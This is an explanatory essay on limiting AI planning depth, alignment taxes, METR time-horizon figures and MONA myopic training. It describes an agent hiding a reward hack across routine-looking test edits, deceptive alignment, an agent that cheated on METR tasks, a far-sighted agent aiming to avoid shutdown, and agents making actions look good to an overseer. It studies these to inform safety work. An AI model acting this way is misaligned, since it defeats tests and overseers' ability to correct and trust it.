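# Restricting AI planning: what it costs in capability, and whether modular planning improves with varied training

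## What planning is, and what an alignment tax is

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences several steps ahead. A chess program plans when it tries out moves and replies before playing one. A software agent plans when it sets out the stages of a repair before editing any file. Planning also lets a system pursue an unwanted goal through a long series of actions that are hard to notice, so some safety researchers propose limiting how far ahead an AI agent plans, or moving its planning into a separate component that people can inspect. Whether developers would accept such limits depends on the alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time they give up by building a system the safer way.

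### The basic terms, in a corridor with a locked door

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system to increase its reward, a number assigned after it acts. An agent is a system that observes its situation, acts, and observes again. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to pick its next action. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* argues for using "policy" for any trained network, because calling a network an "agent" assumes the goal-seeking that researchers are trying to establish.

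In a simple example, an agent starts at C, the middle of a corridor of five cells labelled A to E, and can step left or right. The exit is E, behind a locked door between D and E. The key is in A, and the agent picks it up by entering that cell. The agent gets a reward of 1 only for reaching E. The shortest solution takes six steps, two left to get the key and then four right to the exit, so the correct first move is away from the exit.

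The agent can find that move with tree search. This requires a world model, which predicts what happens after each possible action. From C, the agent predicts the result of stepping left and of stepping right, then does the same from each predicted result, building a tree of possible futures. A tree six steps deep contains 64 sequences of moves. Exactly one ends at the exit, and the agent plays the first move of that sequence.

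Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that a tree with K options at each of N steps contains K^N sequences. Four options and twenty steps give more than a trillion, so practical programs search only part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used method, estimates the value of each move by averaging the results of many simulated continuations, some along promising branches and some along branches it has barely explored.

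The same choice can come from a value function, a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation will bring. The standard definition is

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where s is the situation, r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. After enough practice in the corridor, with γ at 0.9, an agent that acts well would arrive at these numbers:

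| Cell | Value without the key | Value with the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | (entering A gives the key) | 0.73 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.53 | 1.00 |

When the agent is at C without the key, it compares the stored values of B (0.66) and D (0.53) and steps left to B. It doesn't examine any sequence of moves. Its foresight comes entirely from these values, which it learned from earlier experience.

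Definitions differ on whether this counts as planning. *Thinker* (2023), a paper on agents that learn to use a world model, defines planning as interacting with the model to inform the next choice of action, which rules out looking up a stored number. In the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht and Herrmann (2024) count any process that uses a model of the environment to compute a policy for a given goal. By their definition, the table above is a product of planning if the agent calculated it from a world model, but not if the agent learned the same numbers by trial and error, even though it would behave identically. The behaviour matters more for safety than its origin, and in both cases the agent acts for the sake of something six steps away. A more useful distinction is between explicit planning, which is search over predicted situations in steps that people can read and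 limit, and implicit planning, which is foresight stored in a network's weights or internal activity with no visible search.

Many agents mix the two by searching a few steps ahead and then using the value function to score the states where the search stops. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a similar model of human thinking, called plan-until-habit, in which a person thinks ahead to some depth and relies on habit to value anything further ahead. In the corridor, a two-step search compares four sequences. Left-left ends in A with the key, worth 0.73; the other three end in C or D without it, worth at most 0.59. The agent therefore goes left. Without the value function, even a five-step search fails, because all 32 sequences end with no reward and left and right tie.

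### Why anyone would restrict planning

The worry about AI planning starts with what a search procedure can do when its goal is wrong. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described the basic procedure: "search over actions, and for each one predict its consequences", then rank the consequences and choose the action with the highest-ranked ones. Christiano said that an algorithm like this could lead to systems that permanently disempower people. A catastrophe of that sort takes a long and very specific sequence of actions, which does not come about at random, so something has to steer the process towards it.

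Smaller failures have the same structure. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. Suppose a coding agent receives reward when a program passes its tests. It could delete a failing test in one step, but a reviewer would probably notice. It could instead spread the work over ten edits, moving the tests to a new folder, adding a setting that skips the folder under some condition, and much later bringing that condition about. Each edit would look like routine tidying. The first edit earns nothing by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to make it.

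Deceptive alignment also depends on planning far ahead. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, once oversight has weakened. If it doesn't plan that far ahead, it has nothing to gain from pretending.

A developer who accepts this reasoning but still wants a useful agent has to let it do some planning. There are three arguments for keeping as much of that planning as possible in explicit search.

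Search is easier to supervise because the branches of the tree are predicted situations, such as "in A, holding the key". A reviewer can list them, see which one the agent preferred, and forbid some of them, whereas the number 0.66 comes with no explanation. This helps less if the world model represents a situation as a string of figures with no plain meaning, because the reviewer then has to work out what each branch means.

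Search is also less likely to turn useful means into goals. In the table, standing in C has a value of 0.90 with the key and 0.59 without it, although the key itself has never brought any reward. If somebody leaves the door open, an agent that searches with an up-to-date world model walks two steps right and out, while an agent that relies on the table keeps going left to fetch a key it doesn't need until further training corrects the values. The concern is that an agent could pursue money, access or influence in the same way, even when they no longer serve its goal. Kuperwajs and colleagues report the same contrast in psychology, where people can use a mental model to find good actions in situations they have never met, while habit is fast but needs previous experience.

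The last argument is that search depth is a setting a developer can turn down, and that an agent that cannot plan more than a dozen steps ahead cannot be deceptively aligned. This is the most attractive of the three arguments, but I think it is the weakest as it stands.

In the corridor example, a two-step search acted on an outcome six steps away because it was joined to a value function. Reducing the search depth therefore limits an agent's foresight only if nothing else in the system accounts for later outcomes. In the same interview, Christiano said more generally that training is itself a search over network weights, that the weights it favours may themselves do some optimizing, and that developers often add explicit search on top. Whoever runs the agent can also increase the search depth without any new training, and the agent may then behave in ways nobody saw in testing.

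Another proposal, modular planning, separates the planner from the goal. One component works out how to reach a goal that comes from elsewhere, and developers can reuse that component for other goals. In the corridor example, it would take a map, a starting cell and a target, and return a route. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* argues that this idea is coherent, and that a system could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense.

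### The alignment tax

The reference entry *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and Christiano popularized the term. His best-known use of it is in a 2019 conference talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). The reference entry credits him with two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Work on modular planners tries to reduce the tax.

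In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led safety work at OpenAI, Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, this tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds. For GPT-3, the alignment steps took about nine months, and reusing data and code later cut that to about three.

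Leike also proposed converting a performance tax into a monetary cost by measuring how much extra compute the safer model needs at inference time to match the baseline's score. If it must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the extra compute is 30%, because those tasks would have needed one answer each anyway.

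The size of a tolerable alignment tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike wrote that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a rival. For AI systems that do alignment research and have no competitors, a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable.

A more recent definition is a plain subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

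tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general-ability tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe the same model afterwards. They trace part of the loss to interference, in which weight changes made for safety disturb the weights behind older skills. Their remedy strips from each safety update the part that overlaps with a sample of general abilities. On one 7-billion-parameter model it raised the average gain across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness from 33.98% to 42.74%. A measured tax, then, belongs partly to the method and can fall when the method improves.

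An alignment tax can also be negative. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* describes an early case at the AI company Anthropic in which training on human feedback made small language models worse on many tests but improved models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on some of them. The essay also gives a sceptic's reply that such training provided no safety worth mentioning, so calling the result a low alignment tax is a category error. The same objection applies to a limit on planning depth if capability stays the same only because the foresight has moved into the value function, since the limit then hasn't made the system safer.

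Sun and colleagues' formula compares a single model before and after safety training, but a limit on planning often shapes an agent from the start. A fair comparison for planning is therefore between two agents with the same environments, training data and computing budget, only one of which has the restriction. Leike's conversion into computing can also fail for planning. The five-step search in the corridor has already examined all 32 of its sequences, so no amount of extra computing within that limit will find the exit, and the tax on that task is infinite.

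### The two claims in dispute

Arguments about restricted planning often conflate two measures with quite different effects. Limiting planning depth reduces how far ahead a system can look, whereas moving planning into a separate module may leave that unchanged. The capability lost through one measure is therefore poor evidence of how much would be lost through the other.

The first claim is that developers will refuse to restrict planning enough to remove the danger, because doing so reduces capability too much on the tasks they care about. Researchers can test the part about capability by training matched agents that differ in how far ahead they can plan, then comparing their scores on tasks of different lengths. They would also need to check that the restricted agents haven't learned to plan further ahead implicitly. A single average across tasks would hide most of the important variation,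 since a two-step limit doesn't lower scores on a two-step task.

Evidence on refusal has to come from the behaviour of firms. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He notes that the products also differed in other ways. Christiano described how competition puts pressure on firms in such cases. A company may have an algorithm whose outputs are both valuable and dangerous, in each case for reasons nobody there understands. If the company declines to use them, a competitor can take the value it gave up.

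The second claim is that a separate, reusable planner loses little capability because it improves with training diversity, meaning the number of distinct environments or tasks in training and how much they differ. To test this, researchers would increase the number of environments while holding the total amount of training fixed, so that more variety doesn't also mean more practice. They would then test the planner in environments it has not seen. A longer corridor with the key in a different cell tests procedural generalization, which is success in new layouts of a familiar kind of task. A room where the agent must push a block onto a switch tests task generalization, which is success on tasks whose goal or rules were absent from training. A planner that does well in the corridor could still fail in the room.

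Varied training reduces the alignment tax only if the gap between the separate planner and an ordinary, unrestricted agent shrinks as training environments are added, with a similar amount of computing. Improvement in the planner alone is not enough, because varied training may help the unrestricted agent just as much. For example, if the planner's success rate rose from 40% to 70% while the unrestricted agent's rose from 60% to 90%, the tax would still be 20 percentage points.

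## Why a shorter planning horizon should cost capability, and when it does not

Many useful actions take effort now and bring benefits later. A programmer writes tests before writing the feature they check, and a laboratory spends months building an instrument before it measures anything. An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead when it chooses an action. An agent with a short horizon has no reason to do this groundwork unless somebody rewards the early steps. The argument that developers will reject a limit on planning rests mostly on this problem.

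Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. It never begins a long project to gain capabilities that would help only after more than N steps, so people can more easily foresee what it might do wrong. Mistakes in how its reward function values the far future also have no immediate effect on safety. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they had to fight it. These properties are commercial weaknesses, because an agent that never begins long projects to gain capabilities would run a research programme badly, and a business rival could exploit its short-sightedness just as easily.

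### The argument for a high cost

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, want any method of training aligned agents to have no disadvantage in cost or performance compared with other methods, since otherwise somebody has an incentive to build unaligned agents. They also list the planning horizon, along with model capacity and the number of training steps, among the things that can be adjusted to raise or limit an agent's performance.

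Shortening an agent's planning horizon would probably reduce its ingenuity first. Leike and colleagues give the example of move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The value of such a move becomes clear only many turns later. An agent that looks one move ahead could find it only if something else scored the resulting position as good, and a human adviser would have scored it as bad. Leike and colleagues also point out that if users have to demonstrate good actions or put a value on each one, they have to know roughly how to do the task themselves, and the agent typically doesn't end up far better than they are.

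*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two ways to limit an agent's optimization. The first is to make the agent optimize less strongly for its target in everything it does, on the theory that reward hacks take more optimization to discover than the intended behaviour does. Google DeepMind doesn't expect the benefit to justify the lost performance, because this restricts all of the agent's planning and execution. The second, myopic training, is narrower. It trains the agent only on immediate or near-term reward, which removes the pressure to do well over long periods but leaves short-term performance intact. Google DeepMind says that this also reduces performance, and that researchers need more experiments to find out whether such methods can be competitive.

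Competition also favours agents over tools that only give advice. Such a tool has to wait for a person to read its recommendation, act on it and report back. An agent that takes the step itself gets the result at once and can correct its course. It can also choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think, and each of those choices improves its later decisions. A company that puts a person between every two steps therefore loses speed and some of what the system would have learned.

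### What long tasks are worth

The usual evidence on long tasks is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The headline figure is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference article, gives these values from METR's data as of October 2026:

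| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The longest of these is more than two working days of expert labour. On METR's current fit, the 50% length doubles about every 129 days, which gives a rough way to estimate how far a restriction would set a developer back. If a limit halved the length of task a model could finish, its developer would fall about four months behind. Cutting the length to a tenth would put the developer about fourteen months behind, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

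METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and according to Metavert only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human that long. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026, cheated on some tasks. Its figure is about 11.3 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these three figures robust.

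Even perfect figures wouldn't show how much capability an agent loses when its planning is limited. They measure how long a task takes a person, and no formula converts that time into the number of steps an agent has to look ahead. METR notes that agents often finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. An engineer may need two hours to write code that a model can write in one long answer.

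Longer tasks may not need more foresight, either. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved logical reasoning and tool use. Greater reliability alone could let an agent finish much longer tasks, even if it never looks more than one step ahead. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair errors has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps. At 99% reliability per step, that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693.

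The same is true of debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem, which METR regards as typical of multi-hour tasks. The engineer needs to remember what has failed, but can't plan for problems that haven't appeared yet. METR's figures don't compare matched agents with and without a limit on planning.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes a little closer, because it measures how well models do when they must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Across 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 reach 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The gap between three minutes and the many hours METR reports can't be attributed to the loss of visible planning alone, because METR used different tasks and written reasoning also helps with arithmetic,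 recall and checking.

### Reasons a limit might be cheap

Some people argue that developers will accept some restrictions that reduce capability, because restricting one part of a model's capability can make the whole more valuable. Developers train language models on human feedback to stay within a narrow range of helpful text, and customers prefer the result to the unrestricted model because they care more about reliability than range. No company today would pay for the ability to plan over billions of years, as the AI does in the classic story where it turns the universe into paperclips. Competition would force developers to refuse every such restriction only if the market were so efficient that a small handicap was fatal, and a few large, cautious companies may be able to absorb one. Governments can also impose the same restriction on every developer, as they do with safety rules for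 nuclear power.

Planning becomes dangerous long before it reaches a billion years, so the point about paperclips is correct but doesn't resolve much. Even an agent limited to planning three months ahead could treat people as obstacles to its plan. Developers also have a reason to keep extending the limit, because looking further ahead is useful at every stage from minutes to years. A developer whose agents plan a day ahead gains by extending that to a week, and then to a month, and sees the benefit of each extension before anyone knows which one was a mistake.

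The argument that the market has slack looks weak in 2026. Metavert lists six frontier models that three companies released between November 2025 and April 2026, and a company in that race has little room to fall four months behind. Regulation would remove the competitive problem if it covered every developer, but inspectors would need a way to check how far ahead an agent plans, and the corridor example showed that search depth alone doesn't reveal that. The argument that restrictions can add value is the most promising of the four, because we can test whether a shorter horizon ever makes an agent better at its job.

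Developers could also combine short-horizon systems to carry out long projects. One system might choose the goals for a month, another might divide them into days, and others might do each day's work and pass on notes. This would recover some of the lost capability, but the combination may then pursue long projects as single-mindedly as one far-sighted agent would, which the limit was meant to prevent. It also works better when the parts of a project are independent. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one, and so could a thousand short-horizon systems. If the parts depend on one another, somebody needs to plan how they fit together.

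### How much reward lies beyond the horizon

Simple arithmetic puts a ceiling on the loss. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 at each step, and the discount γ is 0.99, so that each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. The most it can ever earn is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

The steps after the first H can contribute at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ) = 100 × 0.99ᴴ

Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the total discounted reward can be at most 100. If the world model is accurate, an agent that makes a fresh H-step plan at every step loses at most 100 × 0.99^H compared with perfect play. That is about 90 for a horizon of 10 steps, 37 for 100 steps and 0.7 for 500. A 500-step limit therefore loses almost nothing, but a 10-step limit could lose about nine-tenths of the maximum reward.

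The ceiling depends heavily on how much the agent's user values the future. With γ at 0.9, the total is at most 10 and the steps after the tenth contribute at most 3.5, or 35% of the total instead of 90%. The ceiling also depends on what counts as a step. Five hundred keystrokes cover a few minutes of work, while five hundred business decisions might cover a year.

The loss can be far below the ceiling, because distant reward matters only if the present choice affects it. If the agent will earn 1 at every later step whatever it does now, ignoring those steps does not reduce its total reward. But in the corridor, a five-step search with no value function loses all the reward.

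In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026), an operator uses forecasts of a certain length to decide when a battery should charge and discharge. Even when the forecasts are perfect, profit stops rising once they extend beyond some length, known in the paper as the effective planning horizon. This is probably because today's decision has little effect on next week if the battery fills and empties within a day. A planning limit set beyond the effective horizon would have no alignment tax.

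In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify several properties of MDPs that cap the loss from a short planning horizon when the model is accurate. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task, consisting of situations, actions, the chances of moving between situations, and rewards. Some of the properties depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions change the situation.

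More foresight does not always improve performance. An agent that optimizes perfectly always does best with full foresight, but *MONA* (2025), which proposes a form of myopic training, points out that an agent with partial foresight can do worse than one with less. Suppose an agent chooses once between a left route that gives rewards of 1, 0 and 10 and a right route that gives 0, 3 and 0. An agent that counts only the first step goes left and collects 11 in total. An agent that counts two steps compares 1 with 3, goes right and collects only 3. An agent that counts all three steps goes left again. A developer who gradually loosens a limit on foresight may therefore see performance fall before it rises.

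### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

So far the agent has had an accurate world model. An agent that learned its model from limited experience will have some of the probabilities wrong, and a long plan relies on more of them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that such an agent can do better with a shorter horizon, even when computing time is unlimited. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible method fits the random quirks of a small dataset.

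Their analysis uses two discounts. One, γ_eval, is part of the task and determines how well the agent has really done. The other, γ, is the discount the agent uses when it plans, and a lower γ means a shorter horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The planning loss is the gap between the best possible policy and the policy the agent chose, in whichever situation that gap is largest. Both policies run in the real environment, and γ_eval sets the score. With probability at least 1 − δ,

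loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ)·R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2·S·A·Π / δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. Π is the number of policies that could be best for the given rewards and planning discount.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It would apply even with a perfect model, and it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model. It falls as n grows, because more data makes the model more accurate, and it rises steeply with γ, because errors build up over more steps.

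Π also grows with γ. When γ is zero, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every situation (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies can be best, and every policy that could be best before still can be. When γ is close to 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies can be best, unless every situation offers the same top reward. With ten situations and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024. An agent with a long horizon therefore chooses from more policies and has more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data.

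The balance between the two parts depends on how much data the agent has. In an example with ten situations, two actions, rewards up to 1, γ_eval at 0.99, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted, the bound is lowest at a horizon of about 3 steps if the agent has 1,000 samples of each action in each situation. That horizon rises to about 30 steps with 100,000 samples and about 96 with a million. The bound explains the direction of the effect, but it is so loose that it gives almost no information about its size. With 1,000 samples, it guarantees only that the loss is below 98.5, and no loss could exceed 100 anyway.

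Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks, each with ten situations and two actions per situation. For each task, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour. They built a world model from each dataset, found the best policy for that model at planning discounts from 0 to 0.99, and scored every policy in the true task. Loss was high at very short horizons, fell as the horizon lengthened, and then rose again. The best planning discount averaged less than about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, although policies were scored over a horizon of about a hundred steps. The best discount increased with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual task.

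The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a benchmark in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The simulator was accurate, but the search could sample only a limited number of possible futures. The rover always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

A more recent planner behaves similarly. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a learned world model on four simulated control tasks, changing only how many steps the planner looks ahead. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The planner makes a new plan from a real observation at every step, so it can correct errors before they spread far.

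Evidence from language models suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model tested became less accurate as the number of future actions it had to predict rose from one to three, even with feedback from earlier tool use. But a three-action answer has more chances for error, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that an agent would do better by planning one action at a time.

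These results support the idea that a limit can improve an agent, but they help the case for safety less than they seem to. The best horizon gets longer as data and computing power increase. A ten-step limit might not reduce performance while the world model is poor, but then reduce it more each year as the model improves. Jiang and colleagues found that no fixed planning discount did best at every dataset size, and that repeatedly re-tuning it on held-out data came close to the best result at each. A developer who re-tunes this way for performance will keep lengthening the horizon, and may not accept later a limit that has no effect on performance today.

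### How far ahead common benchmarks require an agent to look

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much lookahead 155 popular test environments need. The environments were 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of generated games, and 33 grid puzzles. The researchers used a program to work out every situation that could occur in each environment, up to 100 million, so they could calculate perfect play exactly.

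They then considered a very simple way of choosing an action. For each available action, the agent works out the average score it would get by taking that action and then behaving completely at random until the end of the episode, and it picks the action with the highest average. In 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds, an agent that does this at every step plays perfectly. The method would also work in the corridor, since random wandering is more likely to reach the exit in time if it starts one step nearer the key.

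This is one-step lookahead only in a special sense. The agent searches through one action, but the random play that follows still counts reward from much later. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated how many steps an agent needs if it ignores everything after its search ends, and the difference can be very large:

| Environment | Steps in episode | Search needed if random play scores the rest | Search needed if the agent ignores the rest |
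|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 30 | 1 | 5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Freeway | 50 | 1 | 44 |
| Breakout | 200 | 105 | 108 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. A developer could cut the agent's search to a single step without hurting its play, provided the agent has a good estimate of what follows, because that estimate supplies nearly all of its foresight. Without the estimate, the agent would need to look 44 steps ahead to play perfectly, so a limit that also removed the estimate would make it play much worse.

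The two-thirds figure also calls for caution, because researchers already use these environments to test learning algorithms. PPO, a widely used algorithm, learned to play perfectly in 95 of the 155. Simple one-step choice was enough in 80 of those 95, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO did not learn perfect play. Shallow lookahead was thus sufficient more often on the easier problems. The episodes were also short (10 to 200 steps) and involved no randomness.

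Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a learning algorithm based on the one-step method on seven full Atari games lasting up to 27,000 steps. It beat both of the standard algorithms PPO and DQN in two games, and one of them in three more. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from short episodes, but Atari games award points frequently, while a research project or a company's strategy may give no clear feedback for months.

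### Short horizons and risk

A shorter horizon can also make an agent more reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when they run out of a resource, such as a trading program that runs out of money. Each reward raises or lowers the agent's budget. The agent can't lose more than it has, but the person who employs it may have to pay for any losses beyond that.

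Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. The user ends the conversation when patience reaches zero. Suppose 10 points remain and the assistant looks only one reply ahead:

| Reply | Possible results | Average result for the user | Average result counted by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
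| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one. It has only 10 points left, so it loses 10 whether the penalty is 20 or 100, and a larger penalty for the disaster wouldn't change its choice. A larger reward for a safe reply that can't lead to the disaster would work, if there is such a reply.

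A longer horizon changes the choice because the assistant now has future reward to lose. If the rest of the conversation is worth 300 points, a 5% chance of ending it loses 15 points on average, more than the detailed answer can gain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with low budgets tend towards risky actions when the horizon is short and cautious ones when it is long. In the policies they computed, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. The smaller the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions, the longer the horizon has to be before the safe one is the better choice.

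This complicates the safety case for a limit but doesn't reverse it. The far-sighted agent is cautious because it aims to keep operating, and under some conditions it will choose whatever gives it the best chance of survival, even at the expense of reward. Safety researchers worry about that aim in an agent that people may need to switch off. Shortening the horizon weakens the aim but makes the agent more inclined to gamble. Leike and colleagues note a broader trade-off, that a more capable agent may behave in more surprising ways but may also be better at avoiding unsafe situations.

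The mathematical results assume a single resource, a fully known environment and a perfectly rational agent. Under these assumptions, an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the best average result at any horizon, and the budget it needs to do so falls as fewer steps remain. As a precaution, a developer who shortens an agent's horizon could therefore avoid using it when its money, time or users' patience has almost run out.

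## Training an agent to look only one or a few steps ahead

Myopic training limits an agent before anyone runs it, unlike a cap on search depth. It shortens the optimization horizon, which is how many future steps of reward count during training, so the agent gets no credit for rewards that its actions bring after that. Much of the direct evidence comes from Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which researchers at Google DeepMind designed to stop reward hacks that take several steps, including hacks that nobody notices.

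### How MONA changes the training objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at each step, the action with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards up to the end of the task, which is the sum a value function estimates. A large reward at the end therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat every earlier action that helped produce it, even those that looked odd at the time. This is how an agent in the corridor learns to walk away from the exit to fetch the key. A coding agent could learn in the same way to move its tests into a new folder many edits before disabling them.

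Purely myopic training keeps only the first term of that sum, the immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to zero. Training then never reinforces the early edits. But the agent in the corridor doesn't learn to fetch the key either, since no first move from C earns a reward.

MONA fills that gap with a second reward. The agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model that predicts human judgements, or a language model with written instructions. It can take as long as it likes, but it must not use what actually happened after the action. An overseer who knows about the locked door would approve of a step left from C, and then of another from B. The agent would learn the whole six-step route,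 although its training never connected the early moves with the reward at the exit.

How much capability the agent keeps depends on the overseer. *MONA* proves two results for an agent that optimizes perfectly. If approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn from the next situation, the MONA agent also acts optimally. The values in the corridor table would work as this kind of approval, since they rank B (0.66) above D (0.53). If approval instead equals the future reward that a fallible expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. Unlike an agent that only imitates the expert, it can also do better, because it picks the action that would earn the most if the expert took over afterward.

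A variant with a longer horizon adds up the immediate rewards over a window of M steps and adds the overseer's approval at the end of the window. A one-step window gives MONA, and a window as long as the whole task gives ordinary training. Reward beyond the window has no direct effect, whereas a lower γ only reduces the weight of distant reward. If the window is longer than one step, reward beyond it still has an indirect effect. With a two-step window, the best first action depends on the agent's second action, and the agent chooses that second action partly for reward at the third step. *MONA* describes the consequences as hard to predict but probably milder than those of ordinary training.

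### What the agent has a reason to control

The safety argument rests on a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over X if it could get more reward by controlling X directly. To find these incentives, the researchers drew each training method as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through X, to a reward that counts in its training.

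In ordinary training, the agent's action at step i affects the situation at that step and, through it, every later situation. Each situation produces a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every situation and reward from step i onwards. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval at step i count, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two and the situation that produces them.

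Because approval is on that list, the agent still gains by making a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a network could still follow a long plan because of habits it picked up earlier, just as a language model that learned only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs.

### Three experiments with flawed rewards

The researchers tested MONA in three small environments, each with a known flaw in its reward. Every agent therefore has two scores, the reward it trained on and a separate measure of what the designers wanted, and the alignment tax can depend on which score is used. In the two experiments with language models, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could reinforce the action at the first.

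#### Writing tests and then code

In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, which a fixed copy of the same model rated from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. The agent then wrote a program. Its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act like a bad programmer because it was already so good at these problems that training would have improved it little.

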